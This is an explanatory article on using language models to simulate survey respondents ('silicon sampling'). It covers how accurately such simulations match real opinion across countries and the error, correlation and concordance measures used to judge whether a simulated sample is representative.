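# How evenly language models simulate survey respondents across countries, and how to measure whether a simulated sample is representative

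## How language models are used to simulate surveys

Silicon sampling means using a large language model in place of human respondents to answer survey questions. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Because the text includes a great deal of writing about politics, religion, work and family, a model given a description of a person can often continue it with an opinion such a person might hold. A simulated sample is the set of answers, or the share of each answer, that a model produces for a population.

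Researchers adopted the idea quickly. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) lists applications in psychology, economics, sociology, marketing and consumer research. Simulation is attractive because interviews cost money and take months, while a model generates answers in seconds. But the training text covers some populations much more than others, so a method that works well for American voters may work badly for people in Chad or Myanmar.

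### One question, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults in Kenya think that most people can be trusted. The researcher can write a persona prompt, which describes a respondent and asks the model to answer as that person, such as a 34-year-old woman in Kenya who has secondary schooling and trades at a market. The words that name Kenya are the country label. Each prompt represents one person, so the researcher writes a thousand of them, with ages, sexes and levels of schooling in the same proportions as the real population. Alternatively, the researcher can describe the whole population in a single short prompt, such as "adults living in Kenya".

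The question and its answer options come next. According to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), researchers usually ask one question at a time and reset the model after each, which keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. Fast silicon sampling instead uses a single elaborate prompt to generate many simulated respondents at once.

The researcher then counts the answers. If 100 of the 1,000 simulated Kenyans answer that most people can be trusted, the simulated share is 10 percent.

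The reasoning behind the procedure comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, the paper that gave silicon sampling its name and that appeared in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. Internet users are not a cross-section of any country, so a model that receives no description of a respondent will reproduce a skewed public. Their remedy was to take the mix of people from a real survey and only the opinions from the model. With V for the answer and B for the respondent's background,

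P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

P(B), how common each kind of person is, comes from survey or census data. The model supplies P(V | B), how a person of that kind answers. Weighting can therefore correct the mix of people in the sample, but it can't correct errors in the model's answers for a particular group, such as market traders in Kenya.

### The first test: American voters

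Argyle and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned each one's race, gender, age, party, ideology, churchgoing and a few other traits into a short first-person backstory. They then had GPT-3 complete a sentence like "In 2016, I voted for...".

The vote shares that Argyle and colleagues simulated with GPT-3 were close to those in the survey. For Mitt Romney in 2012, the simulated share was 39.1 percent and the survey share was 40.4 percent. For Donald Trump, the simulated and survey shares were 43.2 and 47.7 percent in 2016, and 47.2 and 41.2 percent in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it cannot have contained the 2020 result. The simulated vote matched the individual respondent's reported vote in 85 to 89 percent of cases.

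The fit was uneven even within the United States. Agreement reached 97 percent for strong partisans but was between 53 and 62 percent for pure independents, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. Since the backstories named the respondent's party, much of the overall success probably came from the link between a party and its candidate, which is very common in American text. The paper limits its conclusion to US politics and calls for tests elsewhere. It reports that the simulated half of a companion experiment cost $29.

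### Three ways of reading the answer

A model's "answer" can mean several things, and the choice affects accuracy a good deal.

The most literal reading is to let the model generate one answer per simulated respondent and count the answers, as a pollster would.

A researcher can also read the probability of each answer option directly, because a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it emits one. Argyle and colleagues did this with the candidates' names. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes three practical problems with this method. The researcher has to add up the probabilities of variants ("Don", "donald" and "Tru" all refer to Donald Trump), OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, and a model that tends to begin with "My answer is" will put its probability on "My" instead of on an answer option.

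Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model directly what percentage of Kenyan adults would choose each option. One call can then replace a thousand, because the model does not need to simulate individual respondents. The task is closer to forecasting a poll than to conducting one.

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight variants of these techniques on ten models, using 32 million simulated responses to American and German political surveys. On the German vote data, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 differed by more than 0.35 between techniques, even among set-ups that beat a baseline of shuffled human answers. Forcing the model to pick one of the listed options best matched individuals' answers on most surveys. Asking the model to state percentages best matched the shares of answers within groups.

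Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the distribution of human answers better when asked for percentages than when it generated individual answers. They gave the model 100 American opinion questions and 100 personas. When they repeated the same persona and question 50 times, 57 percent of the pairs they checked produced the identical answer every time. The pooled answers missed the human distribution by 0.46 on average, which means that 46 percent of the answers would have had to move to another option to match. Asking once for percentages cut the error to 0.22, while using personas copied from the survey's actual respondents did not help (0.48). The model also repeated itself on a task unrelated to opinions, returning 42 in 78 percent of calls when told to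 pick a random whole number from 1 to 100.

Jang and colleagues link the collapse to instruction tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor (a "base model") into an assistant. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every training stage, the distance between requested and produced distributions grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 in the final model. Base models were also unreliable samplers, but less so than the tuned models.

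When a study counts a model's generated answers, differences in accuracy between countries may reflect how much citizens disagree as well as gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, a model that always returns each country's most common answer overestimates that answer's share by 10 percentage points where 90 percent of people give it, and by 45 points where 55 percent do. The more divided country appears to be simulated less accurately, although the model identified the most common answer in both.

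### The human surveys that serve as the standard

To judge a simulated national sample one needs real answers from that nation, and researchers take them mostly from a few long-running survey programmes.

The World Values Survey, conducted by national research teams under the World Values Survey Association, has the widest reach of these surveys. Its seventh wave, dated 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 respondents from 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science institute that archives survey data. A sister programme, the European Values Study, covered 36 countries in the same period, and the merged dataset covers 92. In a call for new investigators, the World Values Survey (2025) said it had covered more than 120 countries since it began and aimed to cover more than 80 in its current wave, 2024 to 2026.

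Other survey programmes each cover a single region. The European Social Survey draws new samples every two years in more than thirty countries (European Social Survey, *About ESS*), and 40 countries have taken part over its lifetime (University of Bergen, *European Social Survey (ESS ERIC)*). In Africa, Afrobarometer finished its tenth round in 2025 with 38 countries, and its *Annual report 2025* gives a total of up to 45 since 1999. In Latin America, Latinobarómetro conducts about 20,000 interviews a year in 18 countries, though Mediabanco (2024) reported only 17 for the 2024 round.

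In the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), one institution per nation adds a shared set of questions each year, on a topic that changes. NORC's *About the GSS* reports that the ISSP has 42 member countries. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is the American member and also runs the General Social Survey (GSS), which has covered adults in the United States since 1972.

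People answer these surveys in their own languages, but researchers often give language models the same questions in English. World Values Survey interviewers in Nigeria used Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and those in the Philippines used seven languages. Afrobarometer interviewed 54,436 people in 118 languages for its ninth round, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

### SimBench, a common test

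For some years, each research team chose its own models, questions and measures, so the results were hard to compare. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into one test, including Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro, the European Social Survey and the ISSP. The participants come from more than 130 countries, and only 27.9 percent of the data are from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Eight of the datasets use representative samples. Besides opinion questions, the test includes moral dilemmas, gambles and personality items.

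Each test case gives the model a question and a description of a group, and the model predicts how the group's answers are distributed. In one part, with 7,167 cases, the description covers the whole pool of participants in a dataset. The other part, with 6,343 cases, describes people who share one attribute, such as being aged 30 to 49, and uses questions on which groups differ widely. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities from base models and stated percentages from instruction-tuned ones, because each kind of model does better that way. They kept every question in English to separate skill at simulation from skill at languages.

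The score is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than equal shares for every option. The best of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Newer models may well do better, since scores rose with model size and general knowledge. Because the score is an average over the whole test, two models with the same score could differ widely in how evenly they perform across countries.

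### Four senses of "not trained on"

The common claim that models do worse for populations they were "not trained on" can describe at least four situations, and evidence for one is little evidence for the others.

The broadest explanation for uneven accuracy across countries is that some populations have little online text by or about them. Researchers study this by comparing simulated answers with cross-national surveys and checking whether accuracy is lower for countries with less online text. The cause is hard to isolate because these countries also tend to be poorer and to use less widely spoken languages.

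A population may instead write plenty, but in a language the model handles poorly. Researchers can test part of this by asking the model the same question about the same people in English and in their own language. The comparison shows how well the model handles the language of the question, but not how much it failed to learn from text in languages such as Yoruba or Burmese. That gap remains even when the prompt is in English. SimBench asks its questions in English, so it doesn't test the effect of prompt language.

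A model may do well on a World Values Survey item because it is recalling published results from its training text. Such success is not evidence that it can simulate countries without published polls. Hu and colleagues argue that their test largely avoids this problem because it asks for predicted shares of a whole group. That seems too optimistic for national results, since survey programmes publish such shares in prose, and Afrobarometer alone issued 170 analytical dispatches and 162 news releases in 2025. Better evidence comes from polls and elections held after the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German election for this reason, but a model could still draw on decades of older German polls. A harder test would be to simulate a country such as Chad, where Afrobarometer's partner carried out its first survey from February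 to April 2025, using a model whose training ended before then. Chad also shows that a country can have little published polling even when its official languages, French and Arabic, are widely used online.

Finally, researchers sometimes fine-tune a model (train it further) on real survey answers from some countries, then test it on countries whose answers they withheld. Success shows that what the model learned from the first group carries over to a new country. But the model's original training text still contains whatever the internet holds about that country, so a good result for Germany when its answers are withheld is weak evidence that the method works for a place with almost no text online.

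### Why uneven accuracy matters

Real surveys are scarcest in places with the least money and the fewest research institutions. The World Values Survey expects its national investigators to raise the funds for their own fieldwork, and it was looking for investigators particularly in Central America, Sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. The ISSP has no central funding either; GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme* notes that even long-standing members miss a survey when a grant application fails. A simulation that costs a few dollars looks most useful in these places, but models had little training data about many of them.

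Hu and colleagues warn that such substitution could deprive under-represented communities of their chance to shape decisions that affect them. Jang and colleagues point out that where no human data exist, nobody can verify in advance how accurate a model's stated percentages are. Anyone who simulates an unsurveyed population therefore has to rely on the model's accuracy for surveyed populations, which is reasonable only if the model is no less accurate for the unsurveyed one.

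## What it means for a simulated sample to be representative

A pollster surveying real people can normally estimate how wrong a result may be without relying on past accuracy, because the pollster controlled how people entered the sample. Survey researchers have traditionally used "representative" to describe this selection procedure. A simulated sample has no such procedure, so it can be representative only in the sense that its answers resemble people's answers, which can happen in several ways.

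### What random selection guarantees

When Neyman (1934) wrote about what statisticians then called the representative method, leading authorities gave equal backing to two ways of choosing a sample. One was to draw units at random. The other was purposive selection, in which the researcher picks units that together resemble the population. Random selection has since become the standard in survey research.

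In a probability sample, every member of the population has some chance of selection. Standard methods of inference also require the researcher to know those chances, as Pfeffermann and Sverchkov explain in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*. Knowing them tells the researcher how to weight each answer: someone who had one chance in 10,000 of selection stands for 10,000 people. It also shows how far a result is likely to stray through the luck of the draw. In a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a share p is

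√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is largest when p is one half. With 1,000 respondents, about 95 percent of such samples therefore land within 3.1 percentage points of the true share, or closer, whatever the public thinks. Nobody needs to know the true share to work this out.

For a simulated sample, the margin-of-error formula estimates roughly how much the result would vary if the researcher ran the same prompts through the same model again. If 10 percent of 1,000 simulated Kenyans say that most people can be trusted, the margin is about 2 points. This doesn't measure how far the model's answers are from Kenyans' answers, because no Kenyan had any chance of entering the sample. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) raised the number of simulated Americans from 500 to 5,000, and the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a random sample, a tenfold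 increase would have cut the sampling error by about two-thirds.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people and requires researchers to label any AI-generated cases (*Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, 2026). In an AAPOR task force report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) also object to the word "sample", arguing that silicon sampling is "not a sampling design". Silicon sampling also falls outside total survey error, the profession's usual framework for classifying survey errors, because that framework starts from a human respondent.

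### Prediction or measurement

Morris and colleagues conclude that simulated answers are predictions of public opinion, not measurements of it. They published their study with Verasight, which sells access to human respondents and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation, takes a similar position. In Pew's *Q&A*, its head of survey methods, Courtney Kennedy, gives two reasons for interviewing only real people. The first is accuracy, which Pew has tested in its own experiments, though Kennedy grants that AI may get better at imitating people. The second is that polls give the public a voice, which even a perfectly accurate simulation wouldn't do. This second reason matters most when a poll is meant to tell leaders what people want, and less when a researcher is testing a draft questionnaire.

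On the other hand, one can argue that a prediction may serve some of the same purposes once someone has checked it against people's answers, and that pollsters already rely on predictions. Morris and colleagues put the share of Americans who answer a pollster's calls and texts at roughly 0.5 to 2 percent. Pollsters may know each person's chance of being selected, but they have to model the chance that the person replies. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) finds that random selection still reduces error when few people respond, but doesn't eliminate it.

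Pollsters also use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which estimates the opinion of each small group with a statistical model and then adds up the estimates, weighted by each group's share of the census population. Argyle and colleagues wrote down the same weighted sum for silicon sampling, but with the group opinions coming from a language model. In MRP, the researcher fits them to real people's answers, under assumptions that others can inspect. Rothschild and colleagues warn that a language model may extrapolate beyond the human data in ways nobody can see.

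Opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, offer a precedent within the survey profession for trusting estimates on the basis of checks. Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels* reports that an earlier AAPOR task force found no generally accepted theoretical basis for projecting the panels' results to the general population and advised against calling them representative. Kennedy now says that opt-in polls can come close to random-sample polls on questions such as what all adults think of the president, though they have produced wrong figures for young adults and for rare behaviours. AAPOR lets pollsters report a measure of precision for opt-in samples if they describe the model behind it and how they validated its assumptions.

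Simulation could use the same approach. Rothschild and colleagues describe a "validate-then-simulate" procedure, in which researchers first check that simulated answers agree acceptably with those of real respondents, and only then generate answers at scale. They also describe mixed designs that keep some human respondents and use their answers to correct the simulated ones.

Accuracy on one question doesn't show that a simulated sample will be accurate on another. Morris and colleagues built the strongest simulation they could from census records, about 15,000 past interviews and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On approval of Donald Trump it missed by 2.1 points, about as close as a second real poll of 1,000 people would come. It missed by 12.8 points on how much Americans had heard about a US strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training data ended. Validating the system on presidential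 approval would not have revealed this larger error. Similarly, a check in one country doesn't establish accuracy in another, and Rothschild and colleagues think the populations most expensive to reach are probably also the ones that models simulate worst.

### Five demands, each stricter than the last

If comparison with people is the only test, the researcher has to decide what to compare.

The average is the easiest thing to match. Suppose half the adults in a country rate their satisfaction with life at 3 out of 10 and the other half at 9. A simulation in which everyone answers 6 has exactly the right average, but it leaves out both the miserable and the delighted people, which is an extreme case of variance compression.

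A stricter requirement is that the simulation match the spread of answers, meaning the share of people who give each one. A simulation can do this for the whole population and still be wrong about every group in it. Suppose half of a country's people live in the countryside, where 80 percent support a fuel subsidy, and half live in cities, where 20 percent do. Overall support is 50 percent, and a simulation that swaps the two figures also reports 50 percent. Errors cancelled in a similar way in the simulation by Morris and colleagues. Over 16 questions, it was off by 6.6 points for the public as a whole, but by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because it pulled both parties' supporters towards an even split.

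A simulated sample can match every subgroup on each question and still misrepresent how answers to different questions go together. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) uses the example of life satisfaction and happiness. If half of every group is satisfied and the same half is happy, a model that answers the two questions separately can get both proportions right in every group. Yet a quarter of its simulated respondents will be satisfied but unhappy and another quarter happy but dissatisfied, although no one in the real population is either. Anyone who combines several questions into an index, or asks whether unhappy people vote differently, will get a wrong result from such data.

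The last requirement is that the simulation match individuals. A simulation might produce the right number of people with each combination of answers but assign those combinations to the wrong people. For example, it might swap the answers of two women of the same age, town and schooling, one devout and the other an atheist. The swap doesn't change the distribution of answers in the population, so it doesn't affect a pollster's results. But a researcher who uses the simulation to fill in a question that one of the women skipped would get the wrong answer.

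Perfect success with individuals would satisfy all the other demands, but partial success can work against them. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, give a short proof. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of a group that hold each opinion, with p₁ the largest, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities with which the model gives each one. The expected rate of matches is

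p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ≤ p₁,

and the model reaches the maximum by always giving the most common answer. In a group that splits 60 to 40, that strategy matches 60 percent of individuals. A simulation with the correct 60–40 split matches only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A high match rate, like the one that Argyle and colleagues reported for American votes, is therefore no evidence that a simulated sample has the right spread.

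### Do groups add up to the whole?

In a real survey, the share of women who support legal abortion equals the weighted average of the shares among Protestant women, Catholic women and so on, because the subgroups contain the same women. A language model answers each persona prompt separately, so the weighted average of its answers for detailed groups may not match its answer for the broad group. Li and colleagues call agreement between these levels structural consistency, and they tested language models for it.

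The test used two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. Li and colleagues wrote 395 personas, one for each combination of sex, race, education and religion that occurred in the survey, and recorded the probabilities that GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave to each answer. They then repeated the questions with fewer traits in the personas, and finally with no traits at all.

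GPT-4's answers on abortion depended on how much the prompt said about the respondent. With up to three traits, it mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the prompt also gave religion, it most often answered that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Its accuracy for women was about 0.5 when the prompt gave only their sex, and about 0.35 when Li and colleagues combined the results for the detailed groups. A user could get two different national majorities from the same model by changing the length of the description.

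On immigration, the levels agreed better, but this was because GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models gave nearly every group one dominant answer. When answers are identical, the levels agree automatically. Li and colleagues counted the groups in which more than 95 percent chose the same option. Among real respondents, about 30 percent of groups on immigration and 40 percent on abortion met this threshold, compared with close to 100 and 80 percent for GPT-4. The human figures are probably too high, because the survey had only about 16 respondents per group and a group of one is always unanimous, so the true gap is likely wider.

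The match-rate score did not reflect any of this. On abortion, a sample with exactly the right shares in every group would have scored 0.44 after weighting, lower than GPT-4's 0.49.

Li and colleagues suspect that models give the majority answer because training rewards them for being right as often as possible. This explanation fits the first stage of training badly, because a model that learns to predict text scores best by assigning each continuation a probability equal to its true frequency. Huang and colleagues rely on this when they train a model on individual answers to learn what share of a population gives each answer. The explanation is more plausible for instruction tuning, which Jang and colleagues found widened the gap between the distribution they requested and the one the model produced.

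### Do answers go together as they do in people?

Li and colleagues describe a 2024 study that compared ChatGPT's answers with those of respondents to the American National Election Studies. ChatGPT's average opinions looked about right, but the estimated links between people's characteristics and their opinions often differed from the real ones and sometimes had the opposite sign.

In January 2026, Williams, Weeber and colleagues published a broader test, *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They simulated ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and Middle Easterners. In one method, they gave Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, a persona prompt. In the other, they used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from one group's forum, such as one where people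 ask Germans questions. Each version answered every question 500 times.

OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompting to the real answer shares in eight of the ten groups. To test whether the simulations also reproduced the relationships between answers, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each question and calculated, for every pair of questions, how the two averages rose and fell together across the groups. They then correlated the simulated pattern with the human one. Two random halves of the real survey scored 0.999, and shuffled data scored about zero. Persona prompting scored only 0.158, and OpinionGPT, despite its more accurate shares, scored only 0.090. Phi-3 is far smaller than the leading models, so these low scores are weak evidence of what those models can do.

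This measure uses only group averages, so it doesn't measure whether each simulated person's answers make sense together. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) prove that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group leaves every average, and therefore the score, unchanged, even though no member's set of answers makes sense any longer. They add that the score is still a fair measure of differences between groups.

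Their own measure compares whole respondents. It treats each person as a point defined by 100 answers and finds the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. To focus on people whom the simulation covers badly, it takes the distance that 95 percent of real people fall within, and divides it by the same distance among real people:

respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(human to simulated) / d₉₅(human to human).

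A value of 1 means that the simulated respondents are as good as a new sample of real people. Separate samples of real people scored 1.00. Kumagae and Kaneko applied the measure to the US part of the World Values Survey and to the 2024 American National Election Studies, for hundreds of groups defined by up to eight traits. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers as context.

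| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from each question's real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six language models did worse than independent draws, a procedure that ignores every connection between a person's answers. The comparison somewhat favors the two statistical procedures, because they used data from the people they were tested against, which someone simulating an unsurveyed population would not have. When Kumagae and Kaneko gave the language models the same help by correcting their answer shares for each question, the gap fell only to 1.13–1.15 on the first survey and 1.18–1.23 on the second. Two larger models, GPT-5.4 and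 Gemini 3.1 Pro, came slightly below independent draws on the election survey. No setting beat the statistical model that links pairs of questions.

Some models failed because they simulated only typical people, and others because they simulated people unlike anyone in the survey.

Training can partly correct the problem. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict the share of respondents giving each answer to a question, and a second on complete questionnaires to learn which answers tend to come from the same person. They then reweighted the second model's simulated questionnaires until the shares matched the first model's. They judged the result partly by Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when answers to related questions are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. In European Social Survey countries left out of the training, a model trained on single questions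 produced alphas that differed from the real ones by 0.49 on average. The combined method reduced the difference to 0.03, with equally accurate shares. However, it required data from 28,268 real respondents, and it was tested only on a set of questions about personal values, where answers are easier to link than across a whole survey.

### Similar accuracy across populations

All five demands concern one population at a time. None of them implies representational equality, which means that accuracy is similar across populations, whatever the average accuracy is.

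Suppose one model's estimates of the share of people who choose an answer are off by 2 percentage points in Germany and 18 in Chad, while another's are off by 10 in both. The two models have the same average error, but only the second is equally accurate in both countries. The first is still better for studying Germany. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between the countries. If the second model's estimate is 10 points too high in Germany and 10 too low in Chad, its estimate of the difference between them is off by 20 points.

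A model that simulated every country perfectly would be equally accurate in all of them. If a model is imperfect, we can't infer its accuracy in one country from its accuracy in another, because it learned about each from different text. A model can also be equally accurate across countries by one measure but not by another. For example, a model that gives every simulated citizen the national average answer gets the average right in every country, but it understates the spread of answers, most severely in the countries where opinion is most divided.

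A simulation can improve for every group and still represent some groups less well than others. In the study by Williams and colleagues, fine-tuning brought the simulated answer shares closer to the real ones in all ten groups, but Middle Easterners and older people remained less well represented, possibly because few of them write on Reddit. An index of evenness therefore has to start with a separate error for each population, measured on whichever of the five demands matters for the intended use.

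## Measuring accuracy and its evenness across countries

A researcher can calculate a separate error for each country, then use an index to summarise how much those errors vary. Both steps require choosing a formula, and some common choices can reverse which of two models looks better.

### Errors in the answers themselves

Mean absolute error is the easiest measure to understand. Take the gap between each simulated figure and the real one, ignore its sign, and average:

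mean absolute error = (|s₁ − h₁| + |s₂ − h₂| + … + |sₙ − hₙ|) / n,

where s is a simulated figure, h is the matching human figure and n is the number of pairs. The figures may be percentages or average ratings. With ratings, the error is in scale points, and one point is a large error on a scale from 1 to 4 but a modest one on a scale from 0 to 10. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, therefore rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1 before averaging the errors.

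The measure ignores whether errors are positive or negative, so it doesn't show whether the errors in two countries run in the same direction. It therefore doesn't show whether the simulated difference between the countries is right.

For a question with several answer options, researchers often calculate total variation distance by adding up the absolute errors over the options and halving the total. This gives the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match, and it does not depend on how far they would have to move. On a four-option scale from "a great deal" to "none at all", a model that misplaces 20 percent of answers scores 0.20 whether it puts them one step away or three steps away. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) also reports Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share that has to move by the number of steps, so the same two errors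 score 0.20 and 0.60.

Many cross-national studies use Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) instead. The researcher averages the human and simulated distributions, option by option, and calculates how far each one is from that average. With m = (h + s)/2 for each option,

JSD = ½ Σ h · log(h/m) + ½ Σ s · log(s/m), summed over the options.

With base-2 logarithms, JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy as 1 − JSD, so that higher is better.

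This scale makes moderate errors look tiny. If people split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 50 to 50, the model is 10 points off, but the JSD is only 0.007 and the accuracy is 0.993. The same 10-point error produces a larger JSD when opinion is lopsided. Predicting 85 to 15 for a true split of 95 to 5 gives a JSD of 0.021, three times as much. A country whose citizens mostly agree can therefore seem harder to simulate than a divided one, even if the model's errors in percentage points are the same.

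Published figures also use different versions of JSD. With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.69 instead of 1, and some researchers report the square root, called Jensen–Shannon distance. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses all three versions in different tables. Taking the square root changes the accuracy in the 60–40 example from 0.993 to 0.915. Switching to another measure can change the reported accuracy as much. When Hu and colleagues checked their SimBench results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions had a total variation distance of 0.191 and a JSD of 0.057, so one could report its accuracy as 0.81 or 0.94. They prefer total variation distance, partly because it is easier to interpret.

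### Differences between countries

Comparative researchers often care less about one country's figure than about which countries are higher and by how much. The usual measure is the correlation across country means. For one question, the researcher calculates the average human answer and the average simulated answer in each country, and then

r = covariance(human, simulated) / (SD of human means × SD of simulated means),

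where SD is the standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two sets of averages lie on a straight upward line, and −1 means that the line slopes downward.

Simulated averages can have a correlation of 1 with the real ones and still contain large errors. Suppose the real averages in four countries are 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the simulated ones are 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. The correlation is 1 because each 2-point increase in the real averages matches a half-point increase in the simulated ones. But the mean absolute error is 1.5 points, and the difference between the first and last countries is 1.5 points instead of 6.

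The ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the human one measures the shrinkage. The standard deviation is 0.56 for the simulated averages and 2.24 for the real ones, so the ratio is 0.25. This ratio also misses some errors, since a model that reversed the order of the countries could still have a ratio of 1.

Lin's concordance coefficient combines order, spread and level in one number:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of human means + variance of simulated means + squared difference between their overall averages).

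In the example, the concordance correlation coefficient is 2 × 1.25 / (5 + 0.3125 + 0.0625) = 0.47. It equals the correlation multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which falls when the spread or the overall level is wrong. In Wang's main simulation of 30 European countries, the median value of this factor was only 0.13.

The following table applies the four measures to different simulations of the same countries, whose real averages are 2, 4, 6 and 8.

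| Simulated averages | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Ratio of SDs | Lin's concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A model that answers 5 for every country has the same mean absolute error as one that is 2 points too high everywhere, even though the second model reproduces every difference between countries. Concordance distinguishes all four cases, but you can't tell from a low value whether the order, the spread or the level is wrong. Concordance also depends on how much the countries' real averages differ. If a model is 0.1 points too high everywhere, its concordance is 0.999 for the countries in the table, but only 0.57 for three countries whose real averages are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1.

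Researchers need to calculate these correlations separately for each question, because pooling questions with different scales can inflate the result. For example, a model might always answer 2.5 on a 1-to-4 scale and 5 on a 0-to-10 scale, whatever the country. If three countries really average 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8 on a question with the shorter scale, and 4.5, 5 and 5.5 on one with the longer scale, pooling all six pairs of simulated and real averages gives a correlation of 0.97, even though the model does not distinguish between countries. Wang reports a pooled correlation of 0.82 to show how pooling can mislead; the median for single questions was 0.44.

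### Differences between people in one country

To measure individual-level accuracy within a country, a researcher correlates the simulated answers with those of the matching real respondents. The formula is the same as before, with people in place of countries, so the result is also unaffected by errors in level and spread.

Mixing people from several countries inflates this correlation, because a model can raise it just by giving Finns higher trust scores than Bulgarians, even if it can't distinguish one Finn from another. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the correlation separately for each country, or by subtracting each country's average before pooling. If a model gives everyone in a country the same answer, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Leaving those cases out omits some of the worst failures.

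A correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target either, because people with the same background disagree. Wang fitted an ordinary regression to the human answers to find out how much can be predicted from age, sex, education, income and left–right position. The median correlation between its predictions and people's answers within a country was 0.21.

The ratio of standard deviations also has a within-country version, which measures variance compression directly. It can differ from the ratio across country means. For one of Wang's models, the typical ratio was about 0.6 among people within a country but 0.28 across country means. Wang set 0.9 to 1.1 as the acceptable range in advance. A ratio in that range shows only that the answers vary enough, because adding random noise to a model's answers can bring the ratio to 1 without making any simulated person more realistic.

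### Worth in respondents

An error of 0.02 or a divergence of 0.05 means little to someone deciding whether to pay for a survey. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) similarly points out that a distance can't show whether two distributions are close without a baseline for comparison. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use a small poll as the baseline. They ask how many randomly drawn people would give an estimate as accurate, on average, as the model's.

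Let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be the true shares of a population that choose each option. If a pollster interviews n people at random, the squared errors of the observed shares, added up over the options, average V/n, where

V = θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂) + …

V is large when opinion is divided and small when nearly everyone agrees. Let G be the model's own squared error, also added up over the options. The model is as accurate as r respondents when G = V/r, so

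r = V/G.

If people split 60 to 40 on a question and the model predicts 50 to 50, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 and G is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The prediction is therefore worth 0.48/0.02 = 24 respondents. A poll of that size has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

If the true split is 90 to 10 and the model predicts 75 to 25, V is 0.18, G is 0.045 and the prediction is worth 4 respondents. The larger error explains only part of the drop. If the model had predicted 80 to 20, missing by the same 10 points as in the first example, the prediction would still have been worth only 9 respondents. When most people agree, even a handful of interviews gives a good estimate, so a prediction with the same error is worth fewer respondents.

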